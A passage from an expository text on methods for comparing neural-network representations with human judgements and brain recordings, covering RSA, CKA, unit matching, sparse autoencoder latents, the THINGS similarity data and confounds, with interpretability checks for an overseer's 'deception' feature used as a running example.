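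The study provides slight evidence that IT reflects more than appearance. The species agreed least on two pictures, an eggplant and the back of a human head, which were also the only two that the human participants described as ambiguous.

A correlation of 0.49 might still be close to the best possible, because noise in the recordings lowers every correlation. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score any model could reach given this noise, usually expressed as a range. For the upper end, researchers correlate each person's RDM with the group's average, which slightly overestimates the ceiling because the average includes that person. For the lower end, they leave that person out of the average, which slightly underestimates it. If the range is 0.50 to 0.55, a model that scores 0.52 fits as well as these data can show, while one that scores 0.30 fails to capture some of the structure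 in the data. In a simulation by Nili and colleagues, the model that had generated the data scored within the range. Noisier data have a lower ceiling, though, so a model can also reach the ceiling because the experiment was poor.

### What each measure ignores

RSA is one of many measures for comparing two systems. These measures differ mainly in their invariances, which are the changes to a representation that they ignore. Let $X$ be a table with one row per stimulus and one column per unit of the first system, and let $Y$ be the same for the second system. In both tables, each column has its mean subtracted.

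Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{\top} Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator equals the sum, over all pairs of stimuli, of the product of their entries in $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$. These are the two systems' tables of inner products between stimuli, so CKA compares tables indexed by stimuli, as RSA does. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, note that with suitable centring, RSA and linear CKA are mathematically equivalent.

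The Procrustes distance comes from rotating or reflecting one system until it lies as close as possible to the other:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{R^{\top}R = I} \lVert Y - XR\rVert_F .$$

If one system has fewer units, researchers add columns of zeros to its response matrix. A linear encoding model allows any linear map instead of only a rotation. Neuroscientists often use one to predict the responses of brain voxels, $Y$, from the responses of network units, $X$. They fit the map $L$ that minimises $\lVert Y - XL\rVert_F^2$ on some of the stimuli, then predict the responses to the others and correlate the predictions with the measurements.

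The measures can give different results on the same data. In the example with four stimuli, linear CKA is 0.85, but Spearman's correlation between the RDMs is 0.66. A straight line that predicts B's positions from A's also accounts for 85% of the variance on the stimuli used to fit it. The gap between animals and vehicles dominates CKA and the straight-line fit, whereas a rank correlation gives a swap between neighbouring ranks the same weight whether the distances are small or large.

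Kornblith and colleagues showed in 2019 that a measure that ignores all invertible linear maps is useless once units outnumber stimuli. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the directions in each system that have the highest correlations with directions in the other, is such a measure. One might want to ignore these maps because the next layer of a network can undo them. The smallest case where this fails has two stimuli and two units, before centring. If the first system's activations are the rows of the identity matrix $I$, and the second system's are the rows of any invertible matrix $Y$, then $IY = Y$, so the linear map $Y$ turns the first system into the second. A measure that ignores invertible linear maps must therefore give the two systems the same score in every comparison, however different they are. The same argument works for any number of stimuli, provided there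 are at least as many units and the activity patterns are linearly independent. Wu and colleagues ran into this problem with brain data that had far more voxels than pictures, and left two variants of CCA out of their analysis because the scores were too high throughout.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well the measures distinguish 35 vision models trained on the same images. They grouped the models into families by architecture and by whether training used human labels. A measure did well by their standard if it gave higher scores to pairs of models from the same family than to pairs from different families. They report the difference between the two average scores, divided by the scores' standard deviation, as $d'$.

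| Measure | Changes that leave the score the same | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | Rotation, reflection, shift, uniform scaling | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, shift, uniform scaling | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | Reordering the units; shifting or rescaling single units | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | Rotation, reflection, shift | 2.96 |
| Linear encoding | Any invertible linear map of the predicting system | 2.09 |
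| CCA (two variants) | Any invertible linear map of either system, at least approximately | 1.55 and 1.02 |

Among the measures that fit a map between the systems, those that allow more flexible maps separate the families less well. The measures ranked similarly on fMRI responses from ten visual areas in four people, where a good measure should match the same area across people and separate different areas. But the criterion has a weakness, as Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Measuring the Measures*. Models from different families may really have similar representations, in which case a measure that separates them is picking up differences that don't matter. A measure that mostly detects a network's architecture is of little help to an overseer who wants to know whether the network has a concept.

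### Why rotations hide single features

RSA with Euclidean distances, CKA and Procrustes all ignore rotations. A rotation or reflection $R$ satisfies $R^{\top}R = I$, so for any two activations

$$\lVert R\mathbf{h}_i - R\mathbf{h}_j\rVert^2 = (\mathbf{h}_i-\mathbf{h}_j)^{\top}R^{\top}R\,(\mathbf{h}_i-\mathbf{h}_j) = \lVert \mathbf{h}_i-\mathbf{h}_j\rVert^2 .$$

Rotating a representation preserves the distances between its points, so the RDM stays the same. Rotation also preserves inner products, so CKA doesn't change. Procrustes analysis already searches over all rotations, so an additional rotation doesn't affect the distance it finds.

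However, features are directions, and a rotation moves the units to different directions. Suppose a network has two units. The first is 1 when a text contains deception, and the second is 1 when the text is fiction. The middle column of the table gives their activations for four texts, and the last column gives them after a 45-degree rotation.

| Text | Original units | Rotated units |
|---|---|---|
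| Honest test report | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| False test report | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Novel about gardeners | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Spy novel | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

All six distances are the same in both networks. But in the rotated network, the first unit has the same value for an honest report and a spy novel, and the second has the same value for a false report and a novel about gardeners, so neither unit should be labelled "deception". If people's judgements produced the same RDM, they would match both networks perfectly. RSA can therefore provide evidence that a network as a whole separates deceptive texts from honest ones, but it cannot show that a particular latent does.

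The correlation distance, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues used, is a slight exception. It subtracts each pattern's average across units, so a rotation can change the RDM if it moves the direction in which all units increase equally. This sensitivity to one direction does not help identify any other feature.

One might try to get around the limit by building an RDM from one feature alone. If the feature's activation on stimulus $i$ is $a_i$, the Euclidean distance reduces to

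$$D_{ij} = |a_i - a_j| .$$

Anyone who has the activations can compute this RDM, so it adds no information. It also loses two things, because adding the same number to every activation leaves the distances unchanged, and so does reversing all the signs. A system that places the dog, cat, car and truck at 7, 6, 2 and 0 has the same RDM as system A, which places them at 0, 1, 5 and 7. Likewise, a latent that is active at strength 5 on every deceptive text and inactive on honest ones has the same RDM as one with the reverse pattern. An alarm based on the second latent would go off for honest texts and miss the deceptive ones. For a single feature, researchers do better to compare the activations directly with people's judgements about each text.

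Sparse latents are also hard to compare by rank correlation, because most of their distances are tied. If a latent is active on only one text in a sample of 1,000, about 99.8% of the 499,500 pairwise distances are zero.

### Matching unit to unit

A measure that tracks individual units must be sensitive to rotations. In one-to-one matching, researchers pair each unit in one system with a unit in the other to maximize the average correlation between paired units. They can reorder the units but not mix them. For the two networks in the table above, the best pairing gives an average correlation of 0.71, although linear CKA is 1.

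One-to-one matching needs equal numbers of units. Soft matching drops this requirement by letting a unit divide its weight among several partners:

$$\max_{P}\ \sum_{k=1}^{N_X}\sum_{l=1}^{N_Y} P_{kl}\; r(\mathbf{x}_k, \mathbf{y}_l) .$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_k$ contains unit $k$'s responses to all the stimuli, and $r$ is the correlation. The weights $P_{kl}$ cannot be negative, and each row of $P$ sums to $1/N_X$ and each column to $1/N_Y$. When the systems have the same number of units, soft matching reduces to one-to-one matching.

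These matching measures are useful only if individual units are meaningful. Elhage and colleagues point out that the choice of coordinates in a language model's residual stream is arbitrary. There is therefore little reason to match entries there. Neurons are different because functions such as ReLU act on each one separately, and a rotation before the ReLU generally changes what the network computes. Some directions may therefore be privileged axes, which recur across systems because the systems tend to use them. One can test for this by randomly rotating the representations of one of two systems. CKA will stay the same, but the matching score will fall if the original units lined up.

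Some evidence suggests that both brains and networks have privileged axes. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, cite a 2024 study by Khosla, Williams, McDermott and Kanwisher indicating that units with similar responses recur across networks and across individuals of a species. Longon and colleagues add that these axes need not be interpretable. Two networks might mix the same unrelated features in the same way, so that their neurons would match but still have no simple description.

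### Undoing superposition before the comparison

Two networks may also mix the same features differently. Longon and colleagues calculate how this affects matching scores, assuming the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If a neuron in one network carries a single feature, and its best match in the other network carries an equal mixture of $n$ features including that one, their correlation is $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.58 for three features. This explains the 0.71 in the earlier example, where each rotated unit mixes two features.

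Suppose the neurons of one network carry features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while those of the other carry features 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. Each neuron then shares only one of its two features with its best match in the other network, so their correlation is 0.5. Linear CKA, which ignores rotations, is also 0.5 if the last feature shares a neuron with the first, because each network preserves different combinations of the features and a rotation cannot restore the combinations a network has lost. Two networks can thus store the same features and still look rather different, both on measures that match individual neurons and on measures that ignore rotations.

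If SAEs recover the original features, comparing latents instead of neurons should raise the soft-matching score. Longon and colleagues tested this in October 2025, first on small networks that compressed 64 known features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. They trained two networks of each size from different random starts. The two networks arranged their shared features differently, and almost no neuron had a counterpart in the other network with a correlation above 0.5. Replacing neurons with SAE latents raised the score considerably for 16 and 32 neurons. It lowered the score for 8 neurons, possibly because those two networks had few features in common.

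The researchers then trained pairs of vision models on ImageNet photographs. For a vision transformer, SAE latents matched better than neurons in both layers tested. For ResNet50, an older convolutional network, latents matched better in the late layer but worse in the middle one. Longon and colleagues suggest that the middle layer has less superposition to undo, so the SAE's errors outweigh its benefit.

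The researchers also fitted linear encoding models, in which latents generally predicted another network's neurons better than neurons did. A linear map can undo any invertible linear mixing, so the gain must come from something else in the SAE. One candidate is its nonlinear encoder, which can separate features that no linear decoder can, such as two features stored in one number. When the researchers used latents to predict latents, the scores mostly fell below those for neurons, perhaps because the errors of two SAEs accumulated. Latents also improved predictions of one person's fMRI responses to photographs in high-level visual areas, by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the transformer. Results for the other three people were similar.

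The results fit the idea that superposition hides shared features, but Longon and colleagues note that the SAEs may have constructed new representations instead of recovering old ones. They compared the trained SAEs with random ones to check that the gain did not come merely from more dimensions and sparser activity. A latent that reappears in an independently trained network is less likely to be an artefact of the tool, but it could still have the wrong label. Both networks in each pair learned from the same photographs, so if two properties always occur together in those photographs, both networks may learn a feature for the wrong one.

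### Equivalent codes with different geometry

Two codes can also have different geometries even though they are equally good for the same tasks. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, demonstrate this with four neurons that represent a direction on a circle. Their preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and the whole set starts at an arbitrary offset $\varphi$. For a stimulus at angle $x$, neuron $k$ responds with

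$$h_k(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(x-\theta_k)\big), \qquad \theta_k = \varphi + 90^\circ (k-1).$$

With four test stimuli at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and an offset of 0, each stimulus activates only one neuron, at full strength, so the inner product of any two different patterns is 0. With an offset of 45 degrees, each stimulus falls midway between the preferred directions of two neurons and activates both at 0.71. Stimuli that are 90 degrees apart now share one active neuron, and the inner product of their patterns is $0.71 \times 0.71 = 0.5$. For any offset $\varphi$ between 0 and 90 degrees, this inner product is $\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$.

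A linear readout can recover the direction perfectly from either code, as long as its weights turn with the offset. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove more generally that changing the offset doesn't affect performance on any task that treats all directions alike. But the RDMs differ. With an offset of 0, all four stimuli are the same distance apart, so the RDM doesn't show that they lie on a circle. With an offset of 45 degrees, opposite directions are farther apart than neighbouring ones, as one would expect. Linear CKA between the two codes on these four stimuli is 0.82, and a rank correlation between the RDMs is undefined because all the distances in one of them are tied.

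This is consistent with the argument about rotations. Two codes have the same inner products for all stimuli if and only if a single rotation or reflection of the activations turns one into the other. Changing the offset rotates the circle of stimuli, but because of the ReLU, it does not rotate the activations in their four-dimensional space.

How much this matters in practice depends partly on the number of neurons. If each neuron responds to half the circle and the number of neurons $n$ is a multiple of four, the normalised similarity between stimuli 90 degrees apart varies with the offset by

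$$\Delta = \frac{2}{n}\tan\!\left(\frac{\pi}{n}\right),$$

which is 0.5 for 4 neurons, 0.10 for 8 and 0.02 for 16. Large populations are not automatically safe, however. The variation persists if each neuron responds to a narrower range as the number grows. In some training runs with 15 neurons, the neurons gathered around four directions, and in others a penalty on activity silenced all but four.

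The effect also appears in networks trained on images. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small networks to reconstruct rotated versions of one handwritten Japanese character, then estimated each network's offset. The more two networks differed in offset, the lower their CKA (correlation −0.91). A network's offset had no clear relation to how well it reconstructed the images. So a low score between two networks, or between a network and a person, does not establish that they represent different things.

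The equivalence holds only for tasks that respect the symmetry. If the task is to detect whether a picture is upright, some directions matter more than others, and the offset may affect how well the network performs.

SAEs are often trained with a similar penalty on activity, so the problem may also arise for latents. Suppose a language model represents the time of day as a circle. One SAE might have latents centred on midnight, 6 a.m., noon and 6 p.m., and another might have latents centred on 3 a.m., 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m. A labelling model would give the first set labels such as "midnight" and "noon", and the second set labels such as "mid-morning" and "mid-afternoon", even if both SAEs preserve the time equally well.

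## Measuring the human side of the comparison

To compare a network's geometry with people's, researchers need a table of how far apart items are in people's representations. To test whether a feature is active in the right places, they need a record of where people apply the concept. They have to infer both from what people say and do, or from brain recordings, and each kind of measurement captures only part of a concept.

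To collect similarity judgements, researchers ask people to rate how alike two things are, or to pick the odd one out of three, and then turn the answers into distances between the things. The answers don't include reasons, so someone who groups a wolf with a dog may be thinking of their shape, their ancestry or their teeth.

Category ratings come closer to measuring a concept's extension. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch collected ratings of how typical various things are of their categories. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) digitised these ratings and those from a 1978 study by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg. Robins are rated as typical birds and bats as atypical ones, even though bats are not birds. McCloskey and Glucksberg showed that category membership is also a matter of degree, so the yes-or-no function $C(x)$ used earlier is a simplification.

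Annotated attributes are properties that people list or rate for a concept, such as "has wings". People leave out much of what they know. In *AI‐Enhanced Semantic Feature Norms for 786 Concepts*, an accordion was closer to a geyser than to a flute when only attributes from people were used, and attributes from an AI model reversed the order. How closely a model appears to match people also depends on which attributes are compared. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. The models recovered features unrelated to the senses or movement, but not sensorimotor features.

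Brain recordings don't depend on what people can put into words, but they usually cover few people. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) used fMRI to scan three people looking at 8,740 pictures. The response to a picture of a dog also reflects the picture's colours and background and whatever else the viewer noticed, so researchers still have to work out which part of the response concerns dogs.

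### The THINGS odd-one-out task

The same project collected 4.70 million similarity judgements from 12,340 online workers. On each trial, a participant saw photographs of three objects from a set of 1,854 and clicked on the odd one out. The instructions told participants to focus on the objects but did not define "odd". The third object provides a context for the other two, so a dog and a lobster belong together next to a spade, but perhaps not next to a wolf. Averaging over many third objects gives a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on any one context.

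The 1,854 objects form 1.06 billion triplets, so the judgements cover less than half a percent of them, and a model has to fill in the rest. It gives each object $i$ a list of weights $\mathbf{x}_i$, one per dimension and none of them negative. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their lists, and the probability that $k$ is the odd one out is

$$P(k \text{ is odd}) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_j}}{e^{\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_j}+e^{\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_k}+e^{\mathbf{x}_j\cdot\mathbf{x}_k}} .$$

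Suppose there are two dimensions, one for animals and one for food, and the weights are (1.5, 0) for a dog, (1, 1) for a lobster and (0, 1.5) for a loaf of bread. The dot products are 1.5 for dog and lobster, 1.5 for lobster and bread, and 0 for dog and bread. The model predicts that 45% of people will pick the bread as the odd one out, 45% the dog and 10% the lobster.

Training adjusts the weights to fit the choices, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Researchers then name each dimension, for example "animal-related", by looking at the pictures with the highest weights on it. They name SAE latents in much the same way, so the label on a human dimension can be wrong for the same reasons.

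The axes also depend partly on the method. Rotating them leaves the dot products unchanged, so only the requirement that weights be sparse and non-negative picks out particular axes. People's choices alone therefore don't establish that they think in those dimensions. The number of dimensions varies too. Hebart and colleagues' project found 49 with its first 1.46 million judgements and 66 with the full set, partly because mixed dimensions split, for instance into "plant-related" and "green". *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) reports 68 from the same data, using a related method.

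People often disagree about the odd one out. Hebart and colleagues gave the same triplets to many participants and estimated a noise ceiling of about 68% for predicting single answers, compared with 33% for guessing. The 66 dimensions predict 64% of answers, so most of the errors reflect disagreement among people. When the same person saw a triplet twice, the ceiling was 86%. This figure is probably too high, because the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later and some participants may have remembered their answer. Still, the gap suggests that much of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people.

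A single table of human similarities is therefore an average over people who judge similarity differently. People would probably also differ in their judgments of deception. If competent reviewers disagree about whether a true but misleading answer is deceptive, no latent can match all of their judgments. THINGS can't provide a measure of that disagreement, because it contains only objects that can be photographed.

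### What a vision network shares with people

Mahner and colleagues gave VGG-16, an older network that classifies photographs, the same task. For each triplet, they computed the dot product between each pair of photographs' activations in the network's second-to-last layer, and treated the photograph left out of the most similar pair as the odd one out. They derived 70 dimensions from 20 million of these simulated choices, which drew on 24,102 photographs of the same objects.

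The RSA correlation between the network and people was 0.55. The researchers paired each human dimension with the network dimension that correlated with it most. These correlations reached 0.80 for the best pairs and declined gradually across the rest. The overall match comes from many dimensions rather than a few good pairs, since it took 40 network dimensions to capture 95% of the variance.

Two raters sorted the dimensions by whether they concerned meaning, appearance or both, without knowing which came from people. The human dimensions mostly concerned meaning, while a much larger share of the network's dimensions concerned appearance or both. Four other networks showed the same bias. It was weaker in CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions.

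The study also contains a label that looked right but was wrong. Mahner and colleagues tested the labels of the network's dimensions by making heat maps of the parts of a picture that raised its score on a dimension, generating pictures to maximise that score, and altering the colour, shape or background of existing pictures. The results largely agreed with the labels. Then they looked for pictures that scored high on a human dimension and low on the matching network dimension, or the reverse. Some pictures of animals scored very low on the network's "animal" dimension, while cages, mesh and various natural objects scored high. Cages may have scored high because they appear in photographs of animals, or because mesh resembles some animal textures.

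So "animal" is an inaccurate label, because the dimension misses some animals and includes things that aren't animals. The first three tests didn't reveal this, probably because they concentrated on pictures and properties that the label already suggested. The comparison with people revealed it by supplying an independent score for every object. An overseer could check a deception latent the same way, by having people rate many conversations and then reading those where the ratings and the latent disagree most.

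The 70 dimensions come from simulated choices and may not be units of the network's own computation. A linear map from the activations accounts for at least 75% of the variance in each dimension, but this shows only that the activations contain the information.

### Answers and activations in language models

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the THINGS task to two models that have since been replaced. ChatGPT-3.5 received written descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the pictures. The researchers collected about 4.7 million judgements from each model and derived 66 dimensions from each set.

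| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices that the dimensions predict | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Noise ceiling for those choices | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects placed in the right one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |

Dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport appeared in all three sets. Only the human set had dimensions for white, red, black and tubular things, while the models had narrower categories that the human set lacked, such as headwear and livestock. These two models thus seem to rely on appearance less than people do, whereas VGG-16 relies on it more. A missing dimension doesn't imply an inability to make the distinction. People can tell livestock from other animals, for example, but may not need a separate dimension for it in this task.

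These dimensions describe the models' answers, which can differ from their internal representations. For each of two models with public weights, Du and colleagues built one similarity table from the model's choices and another from its activations, using 48 objects. With Qwen2-VL, which accepts pictures, the table of choices had a correlation of 0.70 with the human table, while the table of activations had a correlation of 0.42 with the human table and 0.38 with the table of choices. With Llama 3.1, which handles only text, the choices and activations matched people about equally well (0.51 and 0.49). A model can therefore answer much as people do while its activations have a rather different geometry, at least by this measure, so human-like answers are weak evidence for the label of any particular feature.

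### Category boundaries without typicality

Shani and colleagues looked directly at the embeddings and activations of more than 40 language models. They clustered 1,049 items using the models' vectors alone, then compared the clusters with the 34 categories in their human data. Their score, adjusted mutual information (AMI), is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. Every model scored above chance, and scores in each model's best layer averaged about 0.55. Size mattered little, since BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger.

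The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close the vector for "robin" is to the vector for "bird", did the same for the other items, and compared the resulting order with people's ratings. Most rank correlations were below 0.2, although one BERT model reached 0.38. The correlations tended to be lower in the layers that separated the categories best than in the input embeddings.

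This result depends on the assumption that a model would represent typicality as closeness between two word vectors. A model might store typicality in some other form and still rank birds sensibly when asked. The gap between answers and activations in Qwen2-VL makes this plausible.

If ordinary activations mix many features, one might hope that SAE latents would match people better. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this by comparing sets of active latents. If $S(w)$ is the set that is active on the word $w$, the similarity of two words is the number of latents they share divided by the number active on either:

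$$s(w,w') = \frac{|S(w)\cap S(w')|}{|S(w)\cup S(w')|}.$$

In the main experiments, on Gemma 3 270M, the best AMI from latents was below the best from embeddings, and correlations with human typicality were close to zero. The overlap between sets matched the similarities among the model's own activations more closely than it matched people's judgements. *ExpertLens* (Fedzechkina et al., 2026) likewise reports that SAE features match human behavioural data less well than the paper's own features, which agree with people about as well as people agree with one another.

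Bolik and colleagues then added adjectives to nouns. Typically, between 20% and 60% of the latents that had been active on the noun switched off, and the share rose with each further adjective. Since a yellow shovel is still a shovel, one would expect the latents for "shovel" to stay active and some latents for "yellow" to become active too. Some of the losses are probably harmless. For example, a latent for nouns that come straight after "a" should switch off in "a yellow shovel". In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had also been active in an earlier layer, so the model may already have used their information.

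Neither experiment tests individual labels. The comparison of sets ignores how strongly each latent is active and gives an obscure latent the same weight as one for tools. But the adjectives could also provide a simple check for any label. If a latent labelled "shovel" is inactive on "yellow shovel", it doesn't cover all the cases its label implies.

### Matching latents to brain responses

Brain recordings allow a comparison without verbal reports, and several groups have used them with SAEs. *Back to the Feature*, which analyses electrical recordings from people listening to a story, gives one reason to use latents instead of raw activations. Different brain regions seemed to match much the same features when the analysis used ordinary activation dimensions, but SAE latents revealed distinct sets of features for different regions and for the times before and after a word began. The regions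 had looked alike only because each activation dimension mixes several meanings.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) matched latents from six vision models to single voxels. Eight people had viewed thousands of photographs in a scanner, and the researchers paired each voxel with the latent whose activations on the same photographs were most similar to its responses. The highest similarity was 0.76, but the average voxel's best match was only 0.24. Both signals are standardised, so this similarity is a correlation, and 0.24 corresponds to about 6% of the variance.

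Choosing the best match from many candidates inflates the correlation, and a single network here has roughly 150,000 latents. But with 9,000 photographs, the best of that many random signals would reach a correlation of only about 0.05, so the average match reflects something real about the pictures, though not necessarily the property in the label. For example, a latent and a voxel in a face-selective area could correlate because both respond to faces, to skin or to round shapes in the middle of a photograph.

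*SAEs-BrainMap* proposes using brain responses as objective probes to identify features. Even if the responses are objective, the name of a brain area is also an interpretation. Researchers call an area face-selective because it responded more to faces than to the other pictures they showed. If that name is mistaken, giving it to a latent repeats the mistake.

*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) used 7-tesla MRI recordings of eight people who heard 200 sentences three times each. For each voxel, a regression picked a small set of sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents from Gemma-2-2B, averaging 18 for the better of two SAEs. These latents predicted the responses about as well as the model's full activations did. For voxels that respond more to abstract sentences, the regression picked a latent labelled "scenery" in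 156 of 160 cases, presumably as a negative predictor, since scenery is concrete. This agrees with an earlier study's conclusion about the same voxels, which was based on human annotations.

Lepori and colleagues wrote the labels by hand after reading the passages that activate each latent most. The regression never uses these labels, so its predictions would be just as accurate if every label were wrong. For example, two of the frequently chosen latents are active only on the first token of a text. If such a latent has strength $a$ there, its average over a sentence of $n$ tokens is $a/n$, which measures only the length of the sentence. The researchers labelled both latents "token count", but a less careful reader could have named them after whatever the short sentences were about.

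*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) does use labels in its analysis. GPT-4 sorted latents from GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B into types such as semantic and syntactic. Two annotators checked a sample and changed 11% of the "semantic" labels. The researchers divided the semantic latents into five groups: concrete things and animals; events; emotions; social and mental life; and places. Before looking at the results, they used three earlier lines of neuroscience research to predict which of five brain regions each group should match best. They then fitted the latents to fMRI recordings of eight people listening to about six hours of stories. The predicted and observed patterns had a rank correlation of 0.72.

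Fixing the prediction in advance removes much of the freedom that Newman's objection depends on. If GPT-4 had assigned the groups at random, the pattern should not have appeared, so the result is evidence that the labels are informative on average. It is much weaker evidence for any one label, because the analysis pools thousands of latents and a single mislabelled one would hardly change the correlation. The test also can't separate all five groups. The predicted regions for concrete things and for places are the same two, the posterior temporal cortex and the angular gyrus, so the test would not reveal whether the method confused objects with places. Nor could it distinguish deception from betrayal, since both would presumably fall under social and mental life.

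### Predicting where a feature will be active

Researchers can also test whether people can use a feature themselves, without measuring a concept separately. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested SAE features from six vision transformers on 377 people. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activate a feature, heat maps of where it is active in them, and a synthetic picture that maximises its activation. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new picture. In the other, they described the feature in their own words.

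The experiment avoids a flaw in older tests, which asked people to choose which of two new pictures activates a feature. Colin and colleagues repeated such a test but replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of the activation range, which give almost no information about the feature. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently by ruling out the wrong answer. ResNet-50 scored higher than the transformer in the original test, 83% to 80%, but its improvement over these baselines is smaller, at about 23 points compared with 26.

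In the clicking task, a score of 50 means that the feature's strength at the chosen point equals its average over the picture. Scores above 50 depend on how the point's strength ranks among all points in the picture. If the average lies at the 80th percentile, a click at the 90th is halfway to the top and scores 75.

| Model | Score for clicks | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
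|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, where their clicks were least accurate and their descriptions agreed least. They also confidently gave some features inaccurate names. A person's confidence is therefore poor evidence that their label is correct, and it would be sensible to have several people label the same feature independently.

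Accurate clicks are evidence that a participant's idea of a feature generalises, because the pictures are new. But participants only mark where the feature is active, on the assumption that it is active somewhere in the picture, so the task can't reveal false alarms. It also tests an idea that the participant may never have put into words. Someone who thinks a feature stands for dogs' faces will click on nearly the same spot as someone who thinks it stands for snouts.

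In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre also compared the click scores with how well each model predicts human similarity judgements in odd-one-out tests. Agreement on THINGS triplets, which mostly involve quite different objects, correlated with the click scores at 0.84. For triplets that test finer visual differences, the correlation was −0.41, which was not significant. With only six models, both figures are uncertain. If the pattern holds, models that share people's broad categories tend to have features that people can recognise, and agreement about fine visual detail adds little.

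## Confounds and the choice of stimuli

Any comparison of a network with people or brains depends on the choice of stimuli. If two properties go together in the stimuli, researchers can mistake a system that responds to one for a system that responds to the other. For example, if the ripe apples are all red and the others are not, a system that responds to redness can seem to respond to ripeness. This problem is less obvious in comparisons of geometry, where the distances between stimuli can match even if the two systems respond to different properties.

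### When only the distances agree

Neighbouring villages often have similar dialects. A village's coordinates and its vocabulary are different kinds of data and can't be correlated directly, but the distances between villages can agree with the differences between their dialects. A system that stored only coordinates and a system that stored only vocabulary would then have similar RDMs, and RSA would give them a high score.

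Let $d_a(i,j)$ be the difference between stimuli $i$ and $j$ in one property, and $d_b(i,j)$ their difference in another. The two properties have a second-order confound when $d_a$ and $d_b$ correlate across pairs of stimuli. This differs from an ordinary confound, in which the values of the two properties correlate across stimuli.

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, show in four studies what such confounds can do. The first study uses points in a plane instead of pictures. Two systems represent the points, and a formula called a kernel gives the inner product of any two representations in each system:

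$$\kappa_1(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \mathbf{x}-\mathbf{y}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \kappa_2(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}) = \frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}}{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{y}\rVert}.$$

The first kernel depends only on the straight-line distance between two points, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The second depends only on the angle between the points as seen from the origin. The underlying representations have little in common, since the first needs infinitely many dimensions and the second places every point on a circle.

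The researchers then drew 100 points from two clusters, and did this for two datasets.

| Dataset | Centres of the clusters | Distance between centres | Cosine of the angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 8) and (8, 1) | 9.9 | 0.25 |
| B | (1, 1) and (8, 8) | 9.9 | 1 |

In dataset A, the clusters are far apart in both distance and angle, so both systems separate them and the two tables of inner products correlate strongly. In dataset B, the clusters are just as far apart but lie in the same direction from the origin. Only the first system still separates them, so the correlation is low. Dujmović and colleagues call a high correlation between systems that work differently a mimic effect. They call it a modulation effect when the correlation for the same two systems changes with the stimuli.

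### Networks that read a single pixel

The second study produces both effects in image classifiers. Dujmović and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as dogs and ships, and measured the distances between the categories in its last convolutional layer. Then they copied the photographs and added one pixel to each, in a position that identified the category. They chose the ten positions so that categories farther apart in the first network also had pixels farther apart in the picture, and the rank correlation between the two sets of distances was above 0.90. They trained a second network on these altered photographs.

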